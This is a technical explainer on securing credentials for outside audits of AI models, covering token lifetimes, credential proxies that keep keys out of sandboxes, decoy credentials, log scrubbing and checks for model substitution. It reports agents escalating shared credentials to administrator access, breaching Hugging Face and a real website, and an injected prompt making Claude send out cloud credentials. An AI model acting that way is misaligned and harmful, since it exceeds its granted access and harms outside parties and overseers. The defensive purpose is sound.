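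The time from theft to lockout includes the time staff take to notice the theft and decide to act, as well as the technical delay. Suppose a thief steals Anna's token at 10:05. The developer's monitoring flags a strange request at 10:25, the staff member on duty decides to revoke access at 10:40, and the authorisation server stops issuing tokens a minute later. If the API looks up each token, the thief loses access at 10:41. If it relies on signed tokens, the thief keeps access until the token expires at 11:00. In the Drift case, 12 days passed between the first known use of the tokens and their revocation, so a faster revocation system would have made little difference unless someone had noticed sooner. A developer that has not decided in advance who may order a revocation will take longer to respond to the 10:25 alert.

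Cached keys can also delay revocation. An auditor can arrange for OpenAI to accept identity statements that the auditor's own system signs. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* says that OpenAI caches the auditor's public signing keys for 600 seconds. If a thief steals the signing key and the auditor withdraws it, OpenAI could accept the thief's statements for up to ten more minutes. A token issued in the tenth minute could last another hour, so in the worst case the thief would keep access for about 70 minutes after the withdrawal. Disabling the account that the tokens act for should be quicker, since OpenAI still applies its usual account checks to each request.

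### Tests that run for days

Auditors object to short-lived tokens because long tests break when a token expires. If a model spends 40 hours on a single task and its tokens last one hour, the software has to renew the token 39 times. If each renewal has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and a failure ends the test, the chance of losing the run is about 32 per cent. Renewing tokens by hand would mean working through the night, so a team may ask for a key that lasts a month.

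Automatic renewal through machine identity is a better approach. The auditor's cloud provider or a SPIFFE service gives the test software a short-lived signed statement that identifies the program. The software exchanges this statement for an access token and repeats the exchange before the token expires. The rule that accepts the statement has to be removed when the engagement ends.

Renewal should start early enough to allow for a second attempt. If the software can try twice and the failures are independent, the chance of losing the 40-hour run falls from 32 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. But failures are often correlated, because a server that is down for one attempt is likely to still be down ten seconds later.

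Anthropic's software tries to renew a token 120 seconds before it expires. If that fails, it keeps using the old token, and if renewal is still failing 30 seconds before expiry, it reports an error. A five-minute fault that spans this period can therefore stop a test. If the software first tried to renew a one-hour token after 30 minutes, it would have another 30 minutes to recover. Anthropic also allows tokens that last up to 24 hours. With 24-hour tokens, the 40-hour run would need only one renewal, but a stolen token would work for 12 hours on average instead of 30 minutes.

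Some interruptions will happen anyway, and how the auditor records them affects the results. Suppose a model completes 57 of 100 tasks and fails 38, and expired tokens cut off the other five. The success rate is 57 per cent if the test software counts those five as failures, and 60 per cent (57 out of 95) if it leaves them out.

Leaving out interrupted tasks can also bias the result, because long tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If each renewal has the same 1 per cent chance of failing, a two-hour task with one renewal has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted, compared with 32 per cent for the 40-hour task. Dropping every interrupted task would remove about a third of the longest tasks and hardly any of the short ones. If the longest tasks are also the hardest, the model will look more capable than it is.

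The auditor should decide before the test how to handle interruptions. If the test software has saved the whole conversation and the state of the machines the model was using, it can resume the task from the same point. Otherwise it should restart every interrupted task from the beginning, however well or badly the model was doing. Restarting only the tasks that were going badly would raise the model's score by giving it a second chance at them.

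For each interruption, the log should record the time of the last accepted request, the error, and the time the test resumed. It should also record whether the task's time limit kept running and the model build before and after the gap, since the developer may have updated the model in between. A reader of the report can then recalculate the score under a different rule. The software should handle the error without showing it to the model, which might treat an expired token as part of the task and try to fix it.

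### What the model APIs support

OpenAI and Anthropic support much, but not all, of this for ordinary customers. OpenAI's project keys and the keys described in Anthropic's *API Keys* can have an expiry date, but both companies also allow keys that never expire. Both let customers exchange a machine identity for a short-lived token.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API keys | Expiry date optional | Expiry date optional; the customer can also switch a key off |
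| Division of an account | Projects | Workspaces, each with its own rate limits |
| Accepted machine identity | Signed identity statement or certificate | Signed identity statement |
| Lifetime of the exchanged token | One hour at most | One minute to 24 hours; one hour by default |
| Renewal | Repeat the exchange | Repeat the exchange, which Anthropic's software does automatically |
| Token bound to a private key | No | No |

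Anthropic and OpenAI both issue bearer tokens in the exchange. Anthropic's *WIF reference* lists the token type as always "Bearer", and OpenAI's documentation says that its tokens use neither certificate binding nor DPoP. When a customer exchanges a certificate, OpenAI also requires an accepted certificate on each later request, which keeps out a thief who has only the token. But OpenAI checks the token and the certificate separately, so someone at the same auditor with a different accepted certificate could use Anna's token. Putting the certificate's fingerprint in the token, as in RFC 8705, would prevent this.

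The permissions are also broader than those in Anna's token. By default, a token from Anthropic's exchange gives the same access as an API key for the same workspace. OpenAI lets customers limit a token to particular API permissions and recommends a separate account for each application. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* likewise presents individual accounts, each with its own audit trail, as a replacement for a shared key.

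Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard key links a request to a project for billing and usage limits but does not identify the caller. Google is moving the Gemini API to "auth keys", which belong to a particular service account and which Google can quickly block if it detects a leak. According to Truffle Security, the Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted standard keys on 19 June 2026, and Google planned to drop all standard keys by September. An auth key identifies the account behind a request, but anyone who copies the key can use it. Auditors who want to avoid stored keys can use Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI models, which accepts the identity of the Google Cloud machine running the software, according to the guide hosted by Mintlify.

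The French developer Mistral lets administrators set a maximum lifetime for API keys, but this limit is off until an administrator turns it on, according to Mistral's *API key expiration policy*. If the limit is set to 90 days, for example, a key created without an expiry date expires after 90 days.

An auditor testing public models can set up most of these protections in its own account without asking the developer. If METR's software had used exchanged tokens in March, the thieves might have found no API key to steal, or only a token that would expire within minutes. Pre-release models may run on separate systems with different rules, so the auditor should ask before the engagement starts whether the same options are available there.

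## Keeping credentials away from the model being tested

In many audits, the test software gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes on a computer in the evaluation environment, and shows it the results. This sometimes continues for hours. People usually call a model working this way an agent. If Anna's token is in a file on that computer, the agent can read it. It might do so because it is stuck and looking for another way to finish the task, or because someone tells it to.

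The attacker in METR's March theft got an API key by telling an agent to reveal it. METR (2026) reports that a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, and that a flaw in the control page silently switched off its login check. The attacker found the page, got the key, and used it for three weeks. The credits would have cost about $600,000, though the model's developer had given them to METR for free. The extra usage did not stand out because METR's own tests are so large, and the key could not carry a spending limit. The thief used an average of about $29,000 in credits a day. At that rate, a $20,000 limit like Anna's would have stopped the thief within 17 hours.

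An agent may also hand over credentials when its own user passes on a malicious instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup steps but included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that filters on the model could not help much, because the request came from the legitimate user. Keeping the file where Claude could not access it would have prevented the leak.

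### The auditor's authority and the model's

Anna's token lets her query the Heron preview 300,000 times with the safety filters off, and a separate role lets her read the developer's test results. The model being tested needs neither. If its task is to find a flaw in a program on a practice server, it needs to run commands on one machine and connect to that server for, say, four hours. Example Audits can give it only that access, and only for the run.

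If the agent had Anna's token, it could also spoil the test. If each run allows 500 calls to the model, the agent could use the token to make thousands more under different instructions, and none would appear in the transcript. Anna would report that Heron solved the task with 500 calls when it had used far more. If the agent could use her role as well, it might find the answers among the developer's files.

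Inspect, open-source test software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps the credential used to call the model outside the sandbox, the closed-off part of the evaluation environment where the model's commands run. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox, calls the model, and sends the commands the model requests into the sandbox. UK AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools.

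Keeping credentials away from the model is harder when the program that drives it, such as a commercial coding agent, has to run inside the sandbox. Such a program is designed to call the model itself using a key. A credential proxy lets it make the call without one.

### How a credential proxy works

METR's Hawk is a platform for running Inspect tests on rented cloud computers, as METR's *Inspect Hawk* explains. It includes a proxy called Middleman, which holds the API keys that model developers have issued. When a program in the sandbox calls the model through Inspect and Hawk, the request goes as follows:

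1. The program sends its request to an address on its own machine, without a working key.
2. A small relay at that address passes the request to Inspect, outside the sandbox.
3. Inspect discards any login details in the request and checks which model the program asked for.
4. Inspect sends the request to Middleman with a short-lived token.
5. Middleman checks the token and whether its holder may use that model.
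6. Middleman adds the developer's API key and forwards the request to the developer.
7. The answer returns the same way, and Middleman logs the model, the job and the amount of text.

In step 3, Inspect serves only models the auditor chose for the test. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* says if the program names any other model, Inspect sends the request to the model under test and logs a warning. Inspect also withholds tools such as web search unless the auditor allows them. Those tools run on the model provider's computers, so an agent in a sealed sandbox could otherwise use them to reach the internet. A proxy that forwarded every request unchanged would protect the key but still let the agent reach the internet through those tools.

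In step 6, Middleman also checks the address to which it will send the key. Its administrators can change the address used for a model, so a dishonest administrator could redirect requests to a private server and collect the key. To prevent this, Middleman has a separate list of the addresses to which each key may go, according to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*. It also gives the same error for a model that does not exist as for one the caller may not use, so guessing names does not reveal which restricted models exist. The group that reached Mythos Preview reportedly guessed a location in a similar way.

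A proxy can protect credentials for other services too. If a task needs files from a private folder on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, Hawk's web proxy can add the access token to requests for pages the auditor has listed, as METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes. The auditor has to choose those pages carefully, because a page that repeats requests back would reveal the token to the model. Docker's sandboxes offer a similar arrangement, in which the agent sees only a placeholder for the credential.

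The proxy must decrypt a request before adding anything to it, then open its own connection to the site. A site that demands a certificate from the program in the sandbox will therefore refuse the connection. An auditor with bound tokens should keep both the token and its private key outside the sandbox, with the service that connects to the site.

An auditor's proxy should reject any key that the auditor did not supply, because hiding the auditor's key does not stop an agent from using someone else's. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork runs code in a sandbox whose proxy originally allowed connections to Anthropic's own API by checking only the destination. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing instructions and an attacker's API key could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only requests with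 the session's own token.

### What a failure exposes

How much an intruder gains depends on which part of the system fails, as the table shows for Hawk. The intruder could be a person or the model under test.

| What the intruder controls | What the intruder gains | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox | Calls to the models chosen for the test, and any site the sandbox may reach | All tokens and API keys |
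| The test software | The run's token, and every model and file it covers | The developers' API keys |
| A Middleman administrator's account | Power to replace keys and change who may use which model | The keys themselves, if the address list holds |
| Middleman itself | Every stored key, for every developer | Only what the developers' own limits protect |

By default, a Hawk run carries the token of the person who launched it, so code that comes with a task can do whatever that person is allowed to do. METR's *Security* warns that if an administrator launches the run, the code can alter other people's results. METR advises administrators to use a separate identity for everyday work. UK AISI expects that an agent may one day try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox. It tells auditors not to use Inspect's simpler mode, which runs the agent alongside the test software with no barrier between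 them, with adversarial models.

A break-in at Middleman would be the worst case, since this one proxy holds the keys to every developer's models. An auditor can reduce the damage by having Middleman exchange its machine identity for short-lived tokens instead of storing keys, an option it supports for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An intruder could still use the models while inside the proxy, but any stolen tokens would soon expire.

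The proxy should also refuse requests when something goes wrong. METR's control page failed to do this in March, when a fault removed the login check but left the page running. If Middleman cannot get a short-lived token for a model, it reports an error instead of using a stored key. This interrupts the test but alerts the auditor to the fault.

### One credential for each run

Suppose Anna plans 300 runs. If they all use one token, an agent that gets hold of it can use her entire allowance of 300,000 requests and $20,000. If each run has its own token, with an equal share of both limits, an agent that gets hold of one can use at most 1,000 requests and about $67. As with separate keys for staff, Anna can also trace and cancel one token without stopping the other 299 runs.

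Hawk can give a run cloud credentials that cover only that run's files, and a token that lets it read a single code repository for an hour. To get them, the run presents a signed statement identifying its job. For the cloud credentials, this check is optional by default. If the statement is missing or names another job, Hawk logs a warning and may still issue the credentials if the person who launched the run has broad enough permissions. To keep runs apart, an auditor has to turn on strict checking.

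Hawk also issues one Middleman token for a whole set of tasks. METR's *Hardening High-Risk Evals* notes that permission to use tools on the provider's computers therefore applies to every task in the set, so a risky task should have its own set. METR's *Running Evaluations* says the auditor must declare every model a test may call, including those that grade or monitor it. That declaration can also serve as the list of models in the run's token.

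Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's tests used the same credential for Artifactory, a store from which agents could fetch software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, agents working on unrelated tasks used that credential to leave each other messages and files, without exploiting any flaw. In late June, agents also exploited a flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's.

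OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests on 5 and 6 July. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages in the same store. Separate credentials would have made the messages easier to trace, but OpenAI would also have had to give each run its own storage to stop them.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but grants no access. The auditor leaves it somewhere the task gives the agent no reason to look, and sets the proxy to raise an alarm if the string appears in a request. False alarms should be rare because nobody has a legitimate use for the decoy, so the proxy can end the run at once. A placeholder like Docker's could serve the same purpose if it appeared in a request to the wrong service.

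Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has been adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, though its report does not describe them. Anthropic has used a related trick. After the February exercise, its staff discussed the malicious prompt on Slack, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

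Decoys work less well in security tests, where searching for passwords may be part of the task. Testers then have to specify in the prompt which credentials are off limits, or agents that are following instructions will set off the alarm. The model may also infer from a clumsy decoy that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. An agent that finds a real key on a public website won't set off the alarm, so testers also need to monitor network traffic.

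### Removing secrets from logs

If the proxy works, the auditor's key never appears in the agent's transcript, but other secrets may, including passwords the agent found and login details for accounts it opened. Before sharing transcripts, the auditor should search them for every credential issued for the test and for strings in common key formats. GitHub's design for AI agents that work on code includes a similar step.

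A search can miss a key that the agent has encoded or split across two lines, so before sharing anything, the auditor should also cancel every credential that the run could reach. The auditor cannot cancel a stranger's password, so it has to warn the owner and withhold that part of the transcript until the owner has changed the password. Replacing each secret with its own fixed label, such as "credential 3", lets readers see when two runs used the same secret.

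Agents as well as people may read old logs and files. In a new OpenAI test on 19 July, agents found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. In UK AISI's tests the same month, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them.

Middleman's most detailed logs omit the part of a request that carries the credential but keep the message, which may contain a secret that somebody typed. METR found that the database behind its public transcript viewer contained some transcripts from sensitive models by mistake, and that a bug could expose them. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR believes that the attackers who probed the system in May never found it. METR now runs its public services in an environment separate from its internal systems. Publishing from a separate,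 checked copy is safer than filtering a live database.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents in three sets of security tests used credentials that nobody had given them. All the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the runs within about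 an hour, and has found no resulting harm.

In one of the 19 actions, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, according to OpenAI (2026). It also opened accounts with other outside services.

The security firm Irregular meant to run its tests offline and told the models they had no internet access. A configuration mistake left the connection open, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, then found credentials and used them to operate it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and said that models from other developers had been involved in related incidents.

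The Hugging Face breach involved the most credentials. On 10 July, an OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The agents used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain the company's internal credentials. According to OpenAI (2026), they also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

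| Incident | Credentials the agents used | Whose they were |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's tests | A GitHub token, and accounts that agents had opened | Another developer's agent had exposed the token; the accounts were with outside services |
| Irregular's tests | Credentials for a real website | The website's owner |
| Hugging Face breach | Users' credentials, then internal ones | Hugging Face, its users, and users of four other services |
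| Activity in Artifactory before the breach | One credential that many tests shared | OpenAI |

Only the Artifactory credential had been issued for testing, and OpenAI had stopped giving it to new tests before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Better auditor tokens, such as one-hour tokens bound to a private key, would not have prevented these events on their own, because the agents could still have logged in to a stranger's account with a password they found online.

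Other controls would have mattered more. UK AISI could have limited which sites the agents could reach, and Irregular could have checked that its environment was sealed. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

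The agents attacked Artifactory because it was one of the few things they could reach. A credential proxy could be attacked for the same reason, since it also sits between the sandbox and the internet. Anthropic found that its own custom proxy failed while established isolation software did not. A credential proxy should therefore do as little as possible, and the auditor should test it as thoroughly as the sandbox.

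### New requirements for outside testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out practices for organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic had paused such outside tests after the incidents, and resumed them with these practices in place:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it.
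- The tester verifies this set-up before every evaluation.
- Before the test, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved.
- The prompt states what is in and out of scope, as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

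The rule about prompts exists because of what happened when models were wrongly told they had no internet access. If a model has been told "You do not have internet access" and then discovers a connection, it may conclude that a real website is part of the simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still makes sense to a model that finds a connection.

The first rule in effect requires a credential proxy or a design like Inspect's, because calls must reach the API without a key in the sandbox. Hawk meets this requirement, but it does not yet check its own configuration or probe the sandbox before a test, so METR tells users to inspect the settings by hand before a sensitive run. An auditor using Hawk would have to add that check and probe to meet Anthropic's terms.

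OpenAI promised on 4 August to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks", including credential handling, isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. The plan in its later technical report concerns its own research systems, which now have tighter limits on network access. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company. Neither the promise nor the plan specifies where an outside auditor should keep a key.

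In August, Irregular was also writing a white paper on containing models during security tests, and OpenAI planned to contribute. UK AISI and Anthropic each planned an independent review by METR, though UK AISI was still settling the scope of its review. Anthropic was still studying why its models had behaved as they did. Its preliminary view was that they may have explained away evidence that they were connected to the real internet.

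UK AISI is introducing finer network controls and live monitoring, and will require staff to justify internet access for each test. METR has hired a security lead, shortened the lifetimes of its credentials and added spending alerts where it can. It has also clarified its rules on putting METR credentials on machines it does not control.

### AI agents as auditors

Auditors also use AI agents in their own work. After the March theft, for example, METR used agents to help determine how far the attacker had got. Such an agent legitimately needs some of the auditor's access, so Example Audits has to decide whose identity it should use.

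An agent that uses a user's identity has all of that user's permissions, as would a script that contains the user's login. If the agent has its own identity, the developer can limit and cancel its access separately, but the records may not show who is responsible for it. Anthropic suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two approaches. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the sandbox. For each session, the agent gets a narrower token that can be cancelled without affecting the user's credentials.

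In Hawk's restricted credentials, the token identifies the individual run as the requester, and a signed record attached to the token identifies the person who launched the run. If something goes wrong, the auditor can cancel access for that run and still know whom to ask about it.

Suppose Anna wants an agent to review 400 transcripts. Its token might let it read one folder and query one model for two hours, but not fine-tune anything or request wider access. If the agent divides the work among 20 helpers, each helper's token should cover only its own 20 transcripts. Each delegation can only remove permissions. Macaroons enforce this by design, and an authorisation server can enforce it with its own rules. The log should record Anna, the agent and the helper.

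Asking Anna to approve each action would be a weak substitute for these limits. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93 per cent of permission requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

The transcripts are also a risk because the model under test wrote them, and they may contain text that the reviewing agent treats as instructions, such as a request to send the files elsewhere. The agent therefore should not have both confidential files and an open internet connection. If another company runs the reviewing model, that company also receives the transcripts. By default, Hawk lets a model read another model's non-public transcripts only if the same company serves both.

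Agents do not yet have a common way to prove to several developers whom they work for and what they may do. Anthropic has called for shared identity standards, and points to a project on AI agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards agency. Until such a standard exists, an auditor can register each agent as software under its own name and make a staff member responsible for it.

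## How the auditor can know which model is answering

A credential identifies the auditor to the developer but gives the auditor no information about the model. Even after a mutual TLS login, the developer's server could be running build 17 of Heron, a later build or a different model, and the auditor couldn't tell which from the connection.

Good credentials might therefore weaken the audits they protect. The argument goes as follows:

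1. The auditor's certificate or token shows the developer that an audit is under way.
2. The developer decides which model and settings answer each request.
3. The developer could therefore give a recognised auditor a safer or less capable model than the public gets, and the auditor might not notice.

### Could a developer treat auditors differently?

The first premise is true by design, since the developer needs to trace requests to a person. Removing the auditor's name would not fully hide an audit, because the developer may recognise it from the questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could recognise well-known test questions by their text, send them to the genuine model, and answer everything else with a cheaper one. The second premise holds for any model that runs on the developer's servers, but not for an open model that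 the auditor downloads.

This shows only that a developer could substitute another model. A favourable report before a release is valuable, and companies in other industries have cheated on tests for smaller rewards. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. But several employees would probably have to know about a substitution, and anyone can test the model after its release, so a large difference would be hard to hide. A small difference, such as a stricter safety filter on auditors' accounts, would be easier to hide.

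There is no public evidence that an AI developer has secretly given an auditor a different model from the one it claimed. The nearest known case involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation and released a different version to the public. Meta had called the entry experimental, but the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one developer tested 27 private variants on the same leaderboard and published the top scorer.

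Substitution by resellers is better documented than substitution by developers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven failed a check of whether their answers fitted the advertised model. Endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the model on Google's own API. These results show that substitution is practical, but not that developers do it. A reseller saves money on every answer from a cheaper model, whereas a developer would save little by deceiving an auditor, who sends few requests.

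Many differences also have innocent explanations. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning text, so both sides knew that METR's access differed from the public's. A developer may also update the model after the audit, change its standing instructions, or store its numbers less precisely to save memory. If Anna tests build 17 and the public gets build 21, her findings may no longer hold, whatever the developer's motives. She therefore needs to know about every difference, which an honest developer has no reason to hide.

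### Confidential test questions

A recognised auditor also risks revealing its test to the developer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* points out that an evaluator who sends prompts through an API risks disclosing "the test" to the "tested". OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for analysing data its users cannot see. Anyone who can search the developer's logs for the name on Anna's certificate can find all her questions, which would otherwise be a few thousand among millions of requests.

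Suppose her test has 200 questions and Heron can solve 60 per cent of them without having seen the answers. If 40 questions leak into the training data of the next version and it memorises the answers, it will solve those 40 and 60 per cent of the other 160. Its score rises to 68 per cent without any improvement in ability. This can happen without cheating, because an engineer might collect old requests as training data without knowing that some came from an audit. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

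Auditors have mostly relied on contracts and on promises not to keep logs. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write on behalf of Google DeepMind that such measures "have long kept external test prompts confidential". *Double Blind Evals*, which the three wrote with others, warns that contracts and zero-logging systems could still fail to prevent accidental leaks.

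A useful retention term specifies how long the developer keeps prompts and answers, who may read them, and that nobody may train on them. It should also cover requests flagged by safety filters, because the developer may want to keep those for longer and the filters are designed to flag questions about dangerous abilities. Even with such a term, the auditor cannot check that the developer has deleted every copy.

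Deletion also creates a problem for the developer, which needs request records to notice a stolen token or an attempt to copy the model. One compromise is to keep the time, size and model build of each request but delete the text. Auditors can protect themselves by holding some questions back. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed. Once an auditor has sent a question through a developer's API, it is safest to assume that the developer may train its next model on it.

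### Checking from an ordinary account

The easiest way for an auditor to detect special treatment is to test the model as an ordinary customer. Anna opens an account that does not mention Example Audits, sends a sample of her questions through it, and compares the answers with those she gets through her auditor's access. For a fair comparison, she has to turn the safety filters back on in her auditor's access and match the other settings. She should also write new questions for this test, because the developer could recognise the old ones.

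A payment card or network address might still reveal the identity of an auditor who uses an account under another name, and the developer's terms may forbid such accounts. The audit contract can allow them without requiring the auditor to say which accounts are hers.

This does not work for a pre-release model, because there is no public service to compare it with. Anna can keep her March answers and repeat the sample when Heron comes out, but by then her report may already have influenced the decision to release it.

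### Anonymous tokens

Privacy Pass, which the internet standards body IETF published in 2024 as RFCs 9576 to 9578, lets a server check that someone is authorised without identifying them. An issuer, such as an accreditation body, checks Anna's identity and signs a batch of tokens for her without seeing them. She later presents one to the developer's API, which checks the issuer's signature and records the token so nobody can use it twice.

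One version of Privacy Pass uses blind signatures. The RSA example from earlier, with public key (33, 3) and private key 7, shows how they work. Suppose Anna's token is 4. She picks a secret number, 2, and multiplies 4 by 2³, which gives 32. The issuer signs 32 by raising it to the power 7 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which is also 32. Anna divides this by her secret number and gets 16, the same signature the issuer would have produced for 4.

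The issuer has seen only the number 32, which could also have come from the token 5 and the secret number 7, since 5 × 7³ is 1,715, which also leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33. Even if the issuer and the developer compare their records, they cannot match Anna's visit to the issuer with the token she used. But the auditors have to check that the issuer gives everyone the same public key, because an issuer that used a different key for each auditor could tell their tokens apart.

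Anonymity depends on how many people hold such tokens. If 12 auditors use them equally, the developer has a 1 in 12 chance of guessing which one sent a request. If only Example Audits has access to the Heron preview, every valid token must be theirs. Even with 12 auditors, the developer knows that the sender is an auditor and could give all 12 the same special version of the model. Hiding that an audit is under way would require ordinary customers to use the same tokens.

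Anonymous tokens also make it harder to trace misuse or revoke one auditor's access, so they are poorly suited to a model with reduced safeguards. They are better suited to spot checks of public models, if the developer sells anonymous access to everyone.

### Statistical tests

An auditor can also look for signs of substitution in the answers. Cai and colleagues tried several methods, mostly on open models, against a provider that was trying to avoid detection:

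- **Recognising a model's style.** Trained classifiers were right about half the time when they had to distinguish a model from a compressed copy, which is no better than guessing. Earlier research had reached about 98 per cent between different models.
- **Asking the model what it is.** Models gave their family name at best, and a hidden instruction could make them give a false one.
- **Comparing the distribution of answers.** This worked to some extent on larger models, but when a compressed copy supplied only 20 per cent of the answers, the test did no better than chance.
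- **Comparing word probabilities.** This was the most sensitive method. But the probabilities varied slightly with the hardware and software, and the auditor needed a copy of the genuine model.

The last requirement rules out most audits of closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by comparing a trusted endpoint with a suspect one. Both are asked the same five simple questions many times, such as a request to pick an item from a short list. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so one might choose 7 far more often than another when asked for a random number.

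Suppose the trusted endpoint answers 7 in 400 of 1,000 responses, and the suspect endpoint does so in 10 of 50. If both gave 7 at the same rate, the suspect endpoint would give it about 20 times on average. A chi-squared test gives a probability (the p-value, p) of about 0.5 per cent that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The method converts the p-value from each of the five questions to tan(π(0.5 − p)) and averages the results. If the other four p-values are each 50 per cent, they add zero to the sum, and the average converts back to a combined p-value of about 2.3 per cent. This is below the usual 5 per cent threshold, so one question can be enough to flag a difference between the endpoints.

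Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including closed ones, in 240 combinations of claimed and actual model. With 250 requests per audit, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time for the four claimed models they examined most closely. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus a one-time cost of up to 96 cents to collect the trusted answers.

The method was designed to catch dishonest resellers, with the developer's official API as the trusted endpoint. An auditor who doubts the developer would instead have to compare their own endpoint with an ordinary account. A positive result would show that the two differ, but not why they differ or which model is behind either. Miao and colleagues found that minor changes in settings could produce a positive result even when the model stayed the same. A developer that knew the five questions could also send those questions to the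 right model, so auditors should write their own and keep them secret.

A provider might use a different model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that first adjusts for differences in settings, then counts answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. The test wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. With 200 requests, it caught a provider that substituted 10 per cent of answers at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, it never caught the provider, even with 400 requests. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights to run the test, so only the developer could run it for Heron.

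For a pre-release model, these methods may be most useful for checking whether the model changes over time. Anna can use 250 of her 300,000 requests to ask a private set of simple questions on the first day, then repeat the questions on the eighth day and again on the public version after release. A mismatch would not prove deception, but she could ask the developer to explain it.

### Attestation and secure enclaves

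Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a machine, gives more direct evidence. It relies on a secure enclave, which encrypts its own memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains that the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and that the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it runs. An audit in an enclave could go as follows:

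1. Anna and the developer agree on the software that will run the test, and each works out its fingerprint.
2. The enclave starts. The chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and the enclave creates a new key pair.
3. Anna and the developer each send the enclave a random number. For each of them, the chip signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprints and the enclave's new public key.
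4. Both check that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is theirs, and that the fingerprints match the agreed software.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the key that unlocks the model's weights so that only this enclave can read it. Anna does the same with the key to her questions. If anyone has changed the software, the fingerprints differ and neither side releases its key.
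6. The enclave runs the test and signs a result that includes the fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the test code. It then shuts down and erases its memory.

The fingerprint is useful only if the auditor knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues recommend building the software from public source code in a way that lets anyone repeat the build and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise Anna would know that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one. Both sides may also want to keep parts of their code secret. The enclave can accept those parts if they use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

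Running the test in an enclave shows which model was tested, but the developer could still give the public a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the public version in an enclave too, one that loads weights only if their fingerprint matches the audited model's. Each user can then check that an answer came from that model. This would fully answer the original argument, but the developer would have to run its whole public service in enclaves.

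### Three trials

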